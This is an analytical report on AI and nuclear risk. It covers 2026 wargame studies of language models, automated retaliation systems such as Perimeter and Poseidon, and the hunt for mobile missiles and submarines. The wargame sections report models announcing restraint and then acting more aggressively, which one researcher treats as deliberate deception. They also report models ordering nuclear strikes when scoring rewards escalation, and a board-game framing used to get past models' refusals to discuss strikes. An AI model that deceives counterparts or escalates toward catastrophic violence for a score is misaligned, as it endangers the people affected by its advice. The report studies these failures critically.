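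In one 15-turn contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then ordered a tactical nuclear strike and won.

The deadline may not have been the only cause. The scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes and more provocative instructions. In one, the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat would destroy the regime, so "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. He does report that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier runs of the first-strike scenario, in which the game did not enforce the deadline, but he gives no figures for them. Even so, a model that looks restrained in a test without a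 deadline could behave very differently in a crisis with one.

### Deception and prediction

Payne compared the models' announcements with their actions. Claude and GPT-5.2 acted roughly as announced about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini half the time. At low levels of conflict, 84 per cent of Claude's actions matched its announcements, but 70 per cent of its actions with values between 200 and 500 went further than it had announced. Its opponents could see this record but failed to adjust to it.

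Payne treats such gaps as deliberate deception and quotes the models' private reasoning. Gemini wrote that "my reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait". But whichever model played Beta was told in its prompt that its leader was unpredictable and kept adversaries guessing. In another passage, Gemini repeated the phrase "intuitive with bravado" from that leader's profile. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style. This is good evidence that the models differ, but a given line about cunning may still come from the prompt.

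His most dramatic example is also weaker than it looks, because GPT-5.2 did not lie on the turn when it attacked. In a game with a 20-turn limit, it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns and then attacked on turn 19. Its announcement and the action it chose that turn both had a value of 725, and an accident turned the action into all-out war. Gemini was surprised because it had dismissed earlier warnings as bluffs.

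On average, Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's action by 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Payne calls the models generally accurate, but an 85-point error at the bottom of the scale is the difference between a diplomatic protest and air strikes deep inside enemy territory, while near the top it is usually less than one step. The direction of the errors is more informative, with GPT-5.2 tending to underestimate its opponents' aggression and Gemini tending to overestimate it.

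The models handled accidental escalations badly. The prompts invited a player to tell its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, but no model ever did, and opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression.

Unlike the models of 2024, which escalated suddenly and without a pattern, these models had recognisable styles and kept track of reputations over long games. They also gave more coherent reasons, which could make bad advice more persuasive.

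### The same model under different rules

GPT-5.2 took part in three of the 2026 studies, so it offers a rough check on how much the rules matter:

| Test | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options to a real state | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead an invented state against a nuclear-armed rival | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with higher stakes | 100% of games |
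| Touchent | Advise a state whose victim cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

The units differ, and Payne's figures include threats to cities and accidents, but these differences cannot explain a gap this wide.

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, ran by far the largest test. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios written by experts and 75 scenarios on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

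The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, with the options in random order. The five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear threats or use more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10 per cent). Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines.

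Touchent found that the language a prompt is written in can change whether a model launches a nuclear weapon. In this game, two countries compete for an imaginary resource, and only one has nuclear weapons. The model advises that country, whose leaders expect it to win, and makes a single decision in the last round. Nine models played versions in which their side was losing, level or comfortably ahead. When its side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent of the English runs and 17 per cent of the Japanese ones.

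In the version of the simulation where Claude was already winning, telling it to do all its reasoning in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. The rate was 37 per cent when the same English prompt told it to reason in Japanese instead. Touchent suggests that Japanese text brings memories of the atomic bombings into the model's reasoning. That is possible, but the experiment does not test it, and five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

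### Where the escalation comes from

Escalation was close to a winning strategy in Payne's game. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and every game had a winner, even those that ended in strategic nuclear war. A model that conceded would have scored worse and received no credit for the lives it saved. Touchent's game rewards escalation even more, since a launch guarantees victory and cannot bring retaliation. In one run, GPT-5.2 justified its launch partly by noting, correctly, that the game did not penalize it.

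League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, tried a less directive game at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Two nuclear-armed states had a border dispute, and the models set their own goals and described their moves freely. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson do not claim to know whether the open goals or the free-form moves mattered, because their game differed from Payne's in both and they ran each version only a few times. To find out, they propose a few hundred runs with one model, varying the goals and the menu of moves separately.

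Other explanations focus on the models' training. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points out that strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model trained on public texts would learn from the exaggerated statements but not the private doubts. Payne suggests that a later stage of training, which rewards answers that human raters prefer, made GPT-5.2 less likely to escalate, and that the deadlines overcame this effect.

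Models behave differently under identical rules, so the rules cannot fully explain escalation. When Touchent's game was run in English with the model already winning, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched and GPT-5.2 always did. Most likely, goals and scoring create the pressure to escalate, and training affects how readily a model escalates in response.

### Fiction and the missing human comparison

Models may choose nuclear war more readily because the scenario is presented as fiction. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The game let Touchent study their reasoning, but it also removed a restraint that might operate in real use. Nuclear use was very rare in Jensen and colleagues' more realistic scenarios, which fits this explanation, but those scenarios also had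 no score to compete for.

League and Dawson note that wargames also push human players towards action, so some of the models' aggression may be an effect of the format. Comparing the models with human players would help to test this, but none of the 2026 experiments does so. Lamparth and colleagues made such a comparison, but with older models and a game without nuclear weapons. Even a good human baseline would show only how people play wargames, because no one has data on how leaders behave in a nuclear war.

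A fixed menu of answers can also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19 per cent of the crisis answers and in 14 of 24 answers on arms control. In all 14, the models proposed conditional cooperation, which the original menu had not offered.

### From player to adviser

The rates of nuclear use in Payne's tournament are not estimates of how likely a government with AI advisers would be to start a nuclear war. The models in the tournament were players, whereas an adviser in a real command system would produce summaries, estimates and options that officers would probably review before a leader saw them. The adviser's instructions, documents and software tools could also make it behave differently from the same model in a test.

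However, a model that only advises leaders can still mislead them. A biased forecast may do more harm than a reckless recommendation because it is harder to recognise. A model that overestimates an opponent's aggression, as Gemini did, would raise a leader's estimate of the likelihood of an imminent attack, bringing it closer to the point where striking first seems better than waiting. A model that underestimates aggression, as GPT-5.2 did, could leave a government unprepared. Payne's models were predicting the moves of other models, so they might make different errors when predicting human leaders.

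Inconsistent advice is dangerous in another way. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one out of five runs on the same question. If five officers each ask it once, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of them gets that recommendation, along with a confident explanation. Nothing in the answer would show that the model usually recommends something else. Officers could reduce the problem by repeating the question, though this would not reveal an error that the model makes every time. Jensen and colleagues also worry that software which suggests nuclear threats so readily could make such threats seem normal. In Payne's games, nuclear threats were more likely to provoke the opponent than to restrain it.

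Models can also influence officials through wargames. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a project by the CIA and the technology investor In-Q-Tel in which people play open-ended wargames with or against characters run by language models. If officials use such games to learn how a foreign leader would respond to a nuclear threat, they may learn the model's tendencies instead. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide evidence about models but very little about human leaders. The same caution applies when a person plays against a model. League and Dawson point out that running a model a thousand times does not remove a bias present in every run.

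## Automated retaliation and uncrewed nuclear weapons

Advice from software is useful only while a leader is alive and in contact with the nuclear forces. A government that expects to lose its leaders in a surprise attack can let officers retaliate without the leaders' order, or automate part of the process. It can also send nuclear weapons to sea without crews. These steps make retaliation more certain but a mistaken attack harder to stop.

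### Planning for the death of the leadership

A decapitation strike aims to kill an opponent's leaders or cut them off from their forces. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) reports that three Russian officials have briefcases that transmit permission to use nuclear weapons: the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Command posts need a code from at least two of them. Without a reserve arrangement, an attack that killed two of the three could leave Russia with intact missiles but no valid order to fire them.

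A state can avoid this by launching on warning, while its leaders are still alive, or by delegating authority in advance. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that American commanders had such authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, to be used if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. British prime ministers write sealed letters for submarine commanders to open if an attack has destroyed the government. An officer with delegated authority might use it too early or refuse to use it. Automation rules out refusal, but it also removes someone who might notice a mistake.

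Guaranteed retaliation can make leaders more patient. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped build the Soviet system, told Wired that it was meant to restrain the Soviet side, according to an excerpt in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow even after his own death had less reason to fire on an uncertain alarm.

### How Perimeter works

Western writers call the Soviet system the Dead Hand or Perimeter. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, considers both names slightly wrong. Perimeter is one of several communication systems for delivering a launch order, while "Dead Hand" has come to mean the whole procedure for retaliating without the leadership. He describes the procedure roughly as follows:

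| Step | What happens | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | A preliminary command enables the transmission of a launch order | The national leadership, normally after a warning of attack |
| Waiting | Command posts wait for the launch order itself | Duty crews |
| Confirmation | Sensors register nuclear explosions on Russian territory | Instruments |
| Loss of contact | A command post can no longer reach the leadership | Instruments and duty crews |
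| Launch order | The post issues the order on its own authority | The duty crew, or nobody in automatic mode |
| Transmission | Command rockets fly over the country and broadcast the order | Rockets |
| Launch | Missiles in surviving silos take off | Launch equipment, without the silo crews |

The Soviet Union tested the last stages on 13 November 1984. According to Blair's account, which draws on interviews with Russian designers and operators, a simulated war room in Leningrad sent an activation message to a radio station near Moscow. The station transmitted a launch order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket took off and relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual in them.

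Accounts differ most on how the launch order comes about. In journalist David Hoffman's account, quoted in Warrior Maven's *This might be Russia's scariest doomsday weapon*, officers in a deep bunker could launch the command rockets if they had permission from above, seismic evidence of nuclear strikes and no working communications. Blair described a much more automated system, in which equipment detected the explosions and the loss of contact and then composed the order itself, with only a small team present to carry out mechanical procedures.

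Soviet planners considered removing that team. According to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026), one early design would have launched the command rockets automatically unless a stop order arrived within a set time. The designers abandoned it because they might not have been able to stop the launch. An internal Communist Party document from 1985 discusses another proposed automatic system, which leaders would switch on only in a crisis. The document says the idea was getting too little attention, which is good evidence that the military was not running such a system at the time.

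The popular claim that AI controls Perimeter has much less support. Ryabikhin describes it as unconfirmed and notes that almost no information about the system comes from official sources. The main exception is a 2011 newspaper interview in which the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed that Perimeter existed and was on duty.

### The bunker under Kosvinsky Kamen

In September 2026, The Sunday Times, the Danish outlet Danwatch and the Russian investigative group Dossier Center reported that Russia had revived the Dead Hand. According to The Insider, they searched about 2.5 million Russian documents and found large purchases for a command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. The purchases included about 20,000 tonnes of steel and peaked in 2020 and 2021. A Russian colonel wrote that the site went on combat duty in 2023 after years of trial operation.

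Podvig agrees that Russia carried out a major upgrade but says it could not have reactivated a system it had never switched off. He regards a command post that can survive an attack as a normal part of a nuclear force. Western experts cited in Yesina's *Russia has modernised the "Perimeter" nuclear retaliation system* (2026), an article in the Russian government newspaper, suggest more specific motives. Jeffrey Lewis points to Russian concern about growing American capabilities, and the Norwegian lecturer Tom Røseth points to the American use of bunker-busting bombs against Iran.

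Viktor Khalin, a retired general who took part in the upgrade, wrote that Perimeter can now work in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. In Russian engineering, an automated system assists a human operator, while an automatic one needs no operator. In *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (2026), the exiled opposition figure Khodorkovsky presented this as the loss of the last human safeguard. Podvig replies that an automatic mode already existed in the 1980s. That is consistent with his 2006 statement that Perimeter had no "automatic response" only if the automatic mode belonged to the command posts and not to the rockets. Khalin described what the equipment can do, and no public source shows that Russia keeps it in automatic mode.

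Podvig also doubts that the mode matters much at this point. If an officer sits inside a mountain and turns a key whenever a red light comes on, a wire from the light to the key would do the same job. He worries more about automation at the start, when people assess a warning and issue the preliminary command. Yarynich recorded a case in which the missile forces' command centre issued that command by mistake. Only one missile division raised its readiness, but the others recognised the error.

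Soviet engineers had less confidence in operators. Ryabikhin writes that the warning satellites were originally meant to have a visual channel so that an operator could help judge whether an attack was real. The engineers later removed it, arguing that highly qualified experts had written the algorithm, whereas operators were less trained and subject to emotion. Stanislav Petrov's judgement in 1983 is an argument for keeping the operator. But Petrov could ask what the ground radars showed, and an officer cut off from the outside world after real explosions would have far less information. Podvig is therefore probably right that a human at the end of the process is a weaker safeguard than one at the beginning.

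### The case for an American Dead Hand

*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons may leave a president too little time to respond. It cited an estimate of six minutes between the launch and impact of a hypersonic cruise missile. The paper considered three options. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could plan to strike first if intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, or it could place missiles close to its adversaries to put them under the same time pressure and push them to negotiate.

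Lowther and McGiffin's fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance for various attacks, and direct the forces. They stressed that this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat. They also acknowledged its weaknesses, writing that AI's failures were numerous and that a system cannot learn nuclear war by repetition as it can learn Go. They wrote that they cared less about which option the government chose than about the shrinking time to respond.

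O'Brien's *Whither Skynet?* (2019) replied within a month that an American Dead Hand should remain "a dead issue". Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025) collects the main objections to automated launch. As with warning software, engineers lack data from real nuclear wars. Hackers might also break into the system, and it could act too fast for anyone to correct it. Schwartz and Horowitz also cite VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggressiveness, and its results contributed to a Soviet alert during a NATO exercise in 1983.

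The argument also has a gap. American submarines could survive an attack that destroyed every silo, so the weak point is the president's ability to send an order. A backup that worked only after nuclear explosions had occurred would address that, as would more airborne command posts or delegated authority. None of these requires software to launch missiles on a warning, which is the step most exposed to false alarms. In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin (2024) returned to the subject and asked whether the present system would let a president decide accurately and in time. They answered, "We do not know." That uncertainty is a good reason to improve the command system, but it applies at least as much to the AI they proposed.

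### Certain retaliation and uncontrolled error

In the threshold model, automating retaliation could make striking first less attractive. Suppose retaliation would inflict a loss of 100 on an attacker, who thinks a decapitation strike has a 40 per cent chance of preventing it. The expected loss from striking first, Lf, is then 60. If automation cuts the chance of preventing retaliation to 5 per cent, Lf rises to 95. If the loss from being struck first, Ls, is 100, striking first looks better only when the attacker is more than 95 per cent sure that the other side is about to attack, up from 60 per cent without automation.

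The price is the chance that the system launches by mistake. Automation reduces the overall risk of nuclear war only if

fall in the yearly risk of a deliberate attack > rise in the yearly risk of a launch by error

If the risk of a deliberate attack is 1 in 1,000 a year and automation halves it, automation removes a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year. To reduce the overall risk, the system must therefore launch by mistake less than once in 2,000 years on average. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence by running the system would take about 6,000 years without a mistaken launch.

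These figures change considerably if leaders switch the system on only in a crisis. Suppose they activate it for one dangerous week every ten years, and nearly all the risk of attack falls in those weeks. The same gain would then justify a chance of error of up to 1 in 200 per activation. This is the best argument for the Soviet procedure over a permanent doomsday machine, but errors are also more likely in a crisis. If an opponent used one nuclear weapon against a remote base and a cyberattack cut communications, both of Perimeter's conditions could be met while the leaders were alive and trying to negotiate.

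An automated system also deters only opponents who know about it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that when the journalist Nicholas Thompson described it to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey said he hoped "to God the Soviets were more sensible than that". The secrecy fits Yarynich's explanation that the system was meant to calm Soviet leaders. Russian officials have since used the system as a threat. LADbible's *Russia has 'Doomsday' nuclear war response that will obliterate anything it targets* reports that in July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chair of Russia's Security Council, told President Trump to remember how dangerous the Dead Hand could be.

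### Whether automated threats are more credible

A nuclear threat may fail because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling compared nuclear standoffs to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether handing a launch decision to a computer has a similar effect.

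Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. In the first version, the warning did not mention nuclear weapons. In the second, Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or elsewhere in Europe if NATO did so. In the third, he added that an AI system would carry out the launch automatically when Russia's sensors detected a NATO attack. In both nuclear versions, participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

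The first two experiments used members of the British public, who all read the vague warning and then one of the nuclear threats. The third used members of Parliament (MPs), who read all three versions. The table compares the automated threat with the one under Putin's control:

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
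| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | Lower, not significant | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

In the first experiment, participants read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that statement from the later experiments because a real system might allow an override.

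The MPs' answers are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to explain. On average they put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5 per cent under human control and 39.1 per cent under automation, yet they were less willing to defy the automated threat. If automation works by making a launch seem more likely, their estimates should have risen noticeably too. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are guesses, and with 117 participants the result could also be partly due to chance.

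In the first experiment, 35 per cent of the public thought nuclear use more likely than not after the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. Explicit threats also increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, so the threatening state might later face a better-armed opponent.

The experiments probably overstate what a government could gain from automation. Participants knew that the system was on, whereas a real opponent would have to take this on trust. A government cannot easily prove that it has given up the ability to switch off its own software. The scenario also involved nuclear blackmail in support of an invasion, not retaliation for a nuclear attack, which is a more believable threat even without automation. Some leaders may still see an advantage in automation, even though several nuclear-armed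 states have pledged to keep humans in control.

### Poseidon

A state can also use uncrewed vehicles to deliver nuclear weapons. Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, designed to cross an ocean and destroy coastal targets. The Barents Observer article *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) gives Poseidon's reported length as 24 metres, its range as 10,000 kilometres and its maximum depth as 1,000 metres. North Korea has announced tests of a smaller underwater drone, Haeil.

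Putin announced Poseidon in 2018. In late October 2025 he said that a submarine had launched one and that its reactor had started and run "for a certain period of time", but he did not claim that it had travelled an intercontinental distance. The Khabarovsk, the first submarine designed to carry Poseidon in regular service, began sea trials on 17 August 2026, six years after it was supposed to join the fleet. It can reportedly carry six Poseidons. ifeng's *Nuclear warhead plus nuclear power* (2026), relaying an article from the Russian newspaper Izvestia, reports that testing was still under way in October 2026. Russian experts expected the navy to receive the Khabarovsk within a year or two and the first Poseidons to begin patrols before 2030.

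Poseidon needs a good deal of autonomy but not necessarily machine learning. It has to run its reactor, avoid obstacles and navigate underwater, where satellite signals do not reach. It could navigate by measuring its own movements and comparing the seabed with a stored map. Coordinates would be enough to find a port, because ports do not move. One of the Russian experts says that Poseidon could also attack groups of ships, which would be much harder because the software would have to find moving targets and distinguish them from other vessels.

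Even at its reported top speed of 110 to 130 kilometres an hour, Poseidon would need more than three days to travel 10,000 kilometres. That makes it a poor choice for a surprise attack from a distant base, although it could arrive without warning if nobody detected it on the way. Its more plausible role is retaliation that missile defences cannot stop. Lowther and McGiffin nevertheless listed it among the weapons that leave a president less time to act.

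A Poseidon's journey is long enough that two governments could agree to a ceasefire before it arrived, so the ability to recall it matters more than it does for a ballistic missile. But seawater absorbs most radio waves. Very low frequencies penetrate only tens of metres, and extremely low frequencies reach a few hundred metres but carry only a few characters a minute. At 1,000 metres the torpedo would be out of radio contact. It could rise at set times to listen for orders, but this would carry some risk of detection.

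Poseidon's designers would also have to decide what it does if it receives no signal after launch. If it continues, a broken antenna or a destroyed transmitter could make a mistaken launch impossible to stop. An enemy could prevent retaliation by destroying the transmitter if the weapon instead aborts, which is the problem a weapon of last resort is supposed to solve. A stop code would allow recall, but an enemy who stole it could use it too. Russia has not disclosed which of these designs it chose, or whether Poseidon can receive orders after launch.

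As long as a Poseidon stays aboard the Khabarovsk, a crew can check the launch order before releasing the weapon. But the Izvestia article describes a Poseidon waiting motionless in the ocean and starting its mission when it receives a signal. It would then have nobody on board to question an order, and its software would have to tell a genuine signal from a forged one.

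## Finding and targeting hidden nuclear forces

Even a launch order that gets through is useless if the enemy has already destroyed the weapons. Nuclear-armed states shield their weapons in silos, hide them on roads or at sea, and build more than an attacker could destroy. Cheap satellites, drones, undersea sensors and software that recognises objects in images make hiding harder. Specialists disagree about whether hiding has become hard enough to endanger a state's ability to retaliate.

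### How the weapons survive

A silo is a reinforced shaft whose location the enemy usually knows, so it protects a missile only against warheads that miss. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), a brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and now has about a 90 per cent chance. If two such warheads were aimed at each of 200 silos, about 166 missiles would have survived in 1985 and about two would survive today, unless the defender launched on warning. The improvement came from better navigation and missile guidance, not from AI.

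Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, called mobile launchers. A nuclear explosion several kilometres away could wreck one, so its safety depends on the enemy not knowing where it is. Crews can move in short bursts at night or under cloud, and stop in tunnels or under bridges or netting.

Missile submarines can hide in the ocean for months at a time, but in port they are easy to see and destroy. A fleet's ability to survive an attack therefore depends on how many of its submarines are at sea. Britain and France may each have only one at sea.

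### From detection to destruction

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to complete a chain of steps:

| Step | What the attacker must do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice that an object is there | Cloud, hills or a gap between satellite passes hides it |
| Identify | Tell a launcher from a lorry or a decoy | The software mistakes one for the other |
| Track | Follow the launcher until the attack | It enters a tunnel or mixes with traffic |
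| Strike | Land a weapon close enough | It moves while the missile is in flight |
| Assess | Check that the launcher is wrecked | Smoke covers the site, or the wreck is a decoy |

The attacker's overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step in the chain. If each of the first four steps works 99 per cent of the time, the attacker destroys a launcher 96 per cent of the time. If the defender finds a disguise that defeats identification half the time, the figure falls to 49 per cent, however good the satellites and missiles are. The attacker can assess the result and strike again, but another long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a surviving launcher could fire in that time.

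A launcher that drives at speed v for a time t could be anywhere in a circle with an area of π(vt)². At 40 kilometres an hour, the circle covers about 140 square kilometres after 10 minutes, 1,260 after half an hour and 5,000 after an hour. If one nuclear warhead disables every launcher within 3 kilometres, an area of about 28 square kilometres, the attacker would need at least 5 warheads to cover the circle after 10 minutes, 45 after half an hour and 178 after an hour.

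Mobile launchers are easier to destroy when they are confined to roads. A launcher limited to one road could be anywhere along a 40-kilometre stretch after half an hour, and seven warheads would cover that stretch. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, similarly estimate that it would take between several and a dozen warheads to destroy a launcher on a single road, and at least several dozen if it could use other roads or drive off them. At 45 warheads per launcher, destroying 100 launchers would take 4,500 warheads, nearly three times the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed each side.

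AI can shrink the search area for a mobile launcher by speeding up image analysis, but the missile's flight time limits the reduction. If analysts need 30 minutes to find a launcher in an image and the missile flies for another 30, the launcher has an hour to move. Software that finds it in one minute cuts the search area from 5,000 square kilometres to about 1,340. Even instant analysis would leave 1,260, because the launcher could still move during the missile's flight.

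The attacker could get around this by sending a missile new coordinates in flight. Fetter and Sankaran report that the United States has not given its nuclear missiles this ability, partly for fear that an enemy could jam the signal or divert the warhead. Ballistic missile warheads also cannot manoeuvre once the missile releases them, about ten minutes after launch. An armed drone near the launcher could strike much sooner, but it would have to get through air defences deep inside Russia or China.

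### What satellites can see

Satellites with ordinary cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, conditions that occur over land about 30 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that a satellite operator could have seen all four at once for less than 1 per cent of the year.

Radar works at night and through cloud. In one mode, a satellite combines echoes received along its path into a detailed image of the ground. In another, it detects moving vehicles by the shift in frequency of their echoes. An attacker would need both modes, because the second loses track of a launcher when it stops.

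Covering a whole country this way used to be too expensive. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a network of 21 radar satellites that would have cost $33–46 billion to build and could have imaged a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5–10 million each. They scan about a hundredth of the area that the 2007 designs would have covered, but Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of them could monitor the Earth's surface persistently.

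*Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis, simulated the tracking of mobile launchers by radar satellites and found that it would take at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars. Cheaper satellites may make that cost estimate too high. The thesis also found that defenders have countermeasures that cost little or that they already own, and this finding depends less on the price of satellites. MacDonald's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023) argued that other scholars underestimate the difficulty of tracking because they assume that crews operate their launchers badly.

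Mobile missile crews might reveal their location, because a nuclear missile is hard to move discreetly. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) points out that a launcher needs guards with their own vehicles, and that most countries keep the warheads with a separate crew. These groups have to communicate, and an enemy could monitor their messages or follow their vehicles with drones, satellites and hacked security cameras. Software that combined many of these clues might find a convoy even without a clear picture of the missile. The defender could switch to landlines or short radio bursts, or set up hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one.

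### Picking a launcher out of the traffic

Identifying launchers is in some ways an ideal task for machine learning. Satellites collect more images than analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives foreign engineers plenty of training images. But launchers are extremely rare among vehicles, so Fetter and Sankaran calculate that software that mistook only 0.01 per cent of other vehicles for launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one.

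That ratio implies about a million other vehicles for each launcher. If intelligence narrowed the search to areas with 10,000 vehicles per launcher, the same software would produce only one false target for each real one. AI is therefore most dangerous to mobile missiles when the attacker already knows where to look from spies, intercepted messages or a unit's habits.

Target-recognition software can also be less accurate than it reports. The US Air Force trained an experimental program to recognise a single surface-to-surface missile seen at an angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported a 90 per cent success rate. A commander who believed a similar claim about 100 launchers would expect to miss 10 but actually miss 75.

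Defenders can exploit such weaknesses. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile in a vehicle that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Even the sharpest satellite image could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads. Defenders can also use decoys that look like launchers, which give the attacker more targets to follow and less confidence that each is real.

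Camouflage can also exploit weaknesses in the software. Patterns that fool one neural network often fool others, so a defender could develop them on its own network without access to the attacker's. Engineers can train software to resist known tricks, but in 2020 researchers defeated 13 recently published methods of protecting networks from such deception. Neither side can be sure of winning, but the attacker has more to lose because the defender may keep its best disguises for wartime and the attacker would have only one chance to see through them.

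### The odds of destroying every launcher

Suppose an attacker strikes 100 launchers and has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent, and on average five survive. At 99 per cent per launcher, the chance of destroying all of them rises to about 37 per cent, and there is a 26 per cent chance that at least two survive. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one.

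Some failures would affect many launchers at once. The attacker's software might not detect launchers under a new kind of netting, or the defender might jam the satellites. If there is a 5 per cent chance that such a failure saves half of 100 launchers, the attacker's chance of destroying them all cannot exceed 95 per cent, no matter how well everything else works.

Shared causes can also favour the attacker. Suppose a spy supplies a feed that has a 95 per cent chance of giving the correct position of every launcher and a 5 per cent chance of being completely false. Each launcher has a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, as in the first example, but the chance of destroying all 100 rises from 0.6 per cent to 95 per cent. If the feed is false, all 100 survive. A planner who knows only the average success rate therefore knows very little about the risk of retaliation.

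An attacker that used the same AI model to identify every launcher could be more likely either to find them all or to miss many, because the model could repeat the same error. The attacker could not determine from peacetime tests which outcome was more likely, because the defender would not reveal all its countermeasures. The attacker would also have to destroy silos, submarines and bombers at the same time, often by different methods.

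### Why submarines are harder to find

Seawater blocks light and most radio waves, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar picks up noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller without revealing the searcher. Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo, but the submarine can usually hear the pulse from farther away than the searcher can detect the echo. Nuclear submarines have become so hard to detect that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French missile submarine did in 2009 (Stefanick 2025, *Undersea nuclear forces*).

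Like early-warning sensors, passive sonar looks for rare targets, so even a very low error rate can produce frequent false alarms. Searching a large area involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound is a submarine or noise. At a million decisions an hour, a one-in-a-million error rate produces an average of one false alarm an hour. Operators can reduce false alarms by making the system less sensitive, but they will then miss quieter submarines. Finabel (2026) adds that passive sonar cannot reliably tell a missile submarine from one without nuclear weapons, and that active sonar usually does worse.

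The submarine also moves during the search. If T is the time needed to sweep the whole area once, a standard model gives the chance of finding a randomly moving submarine by time t as

1 − e^(−t/T)

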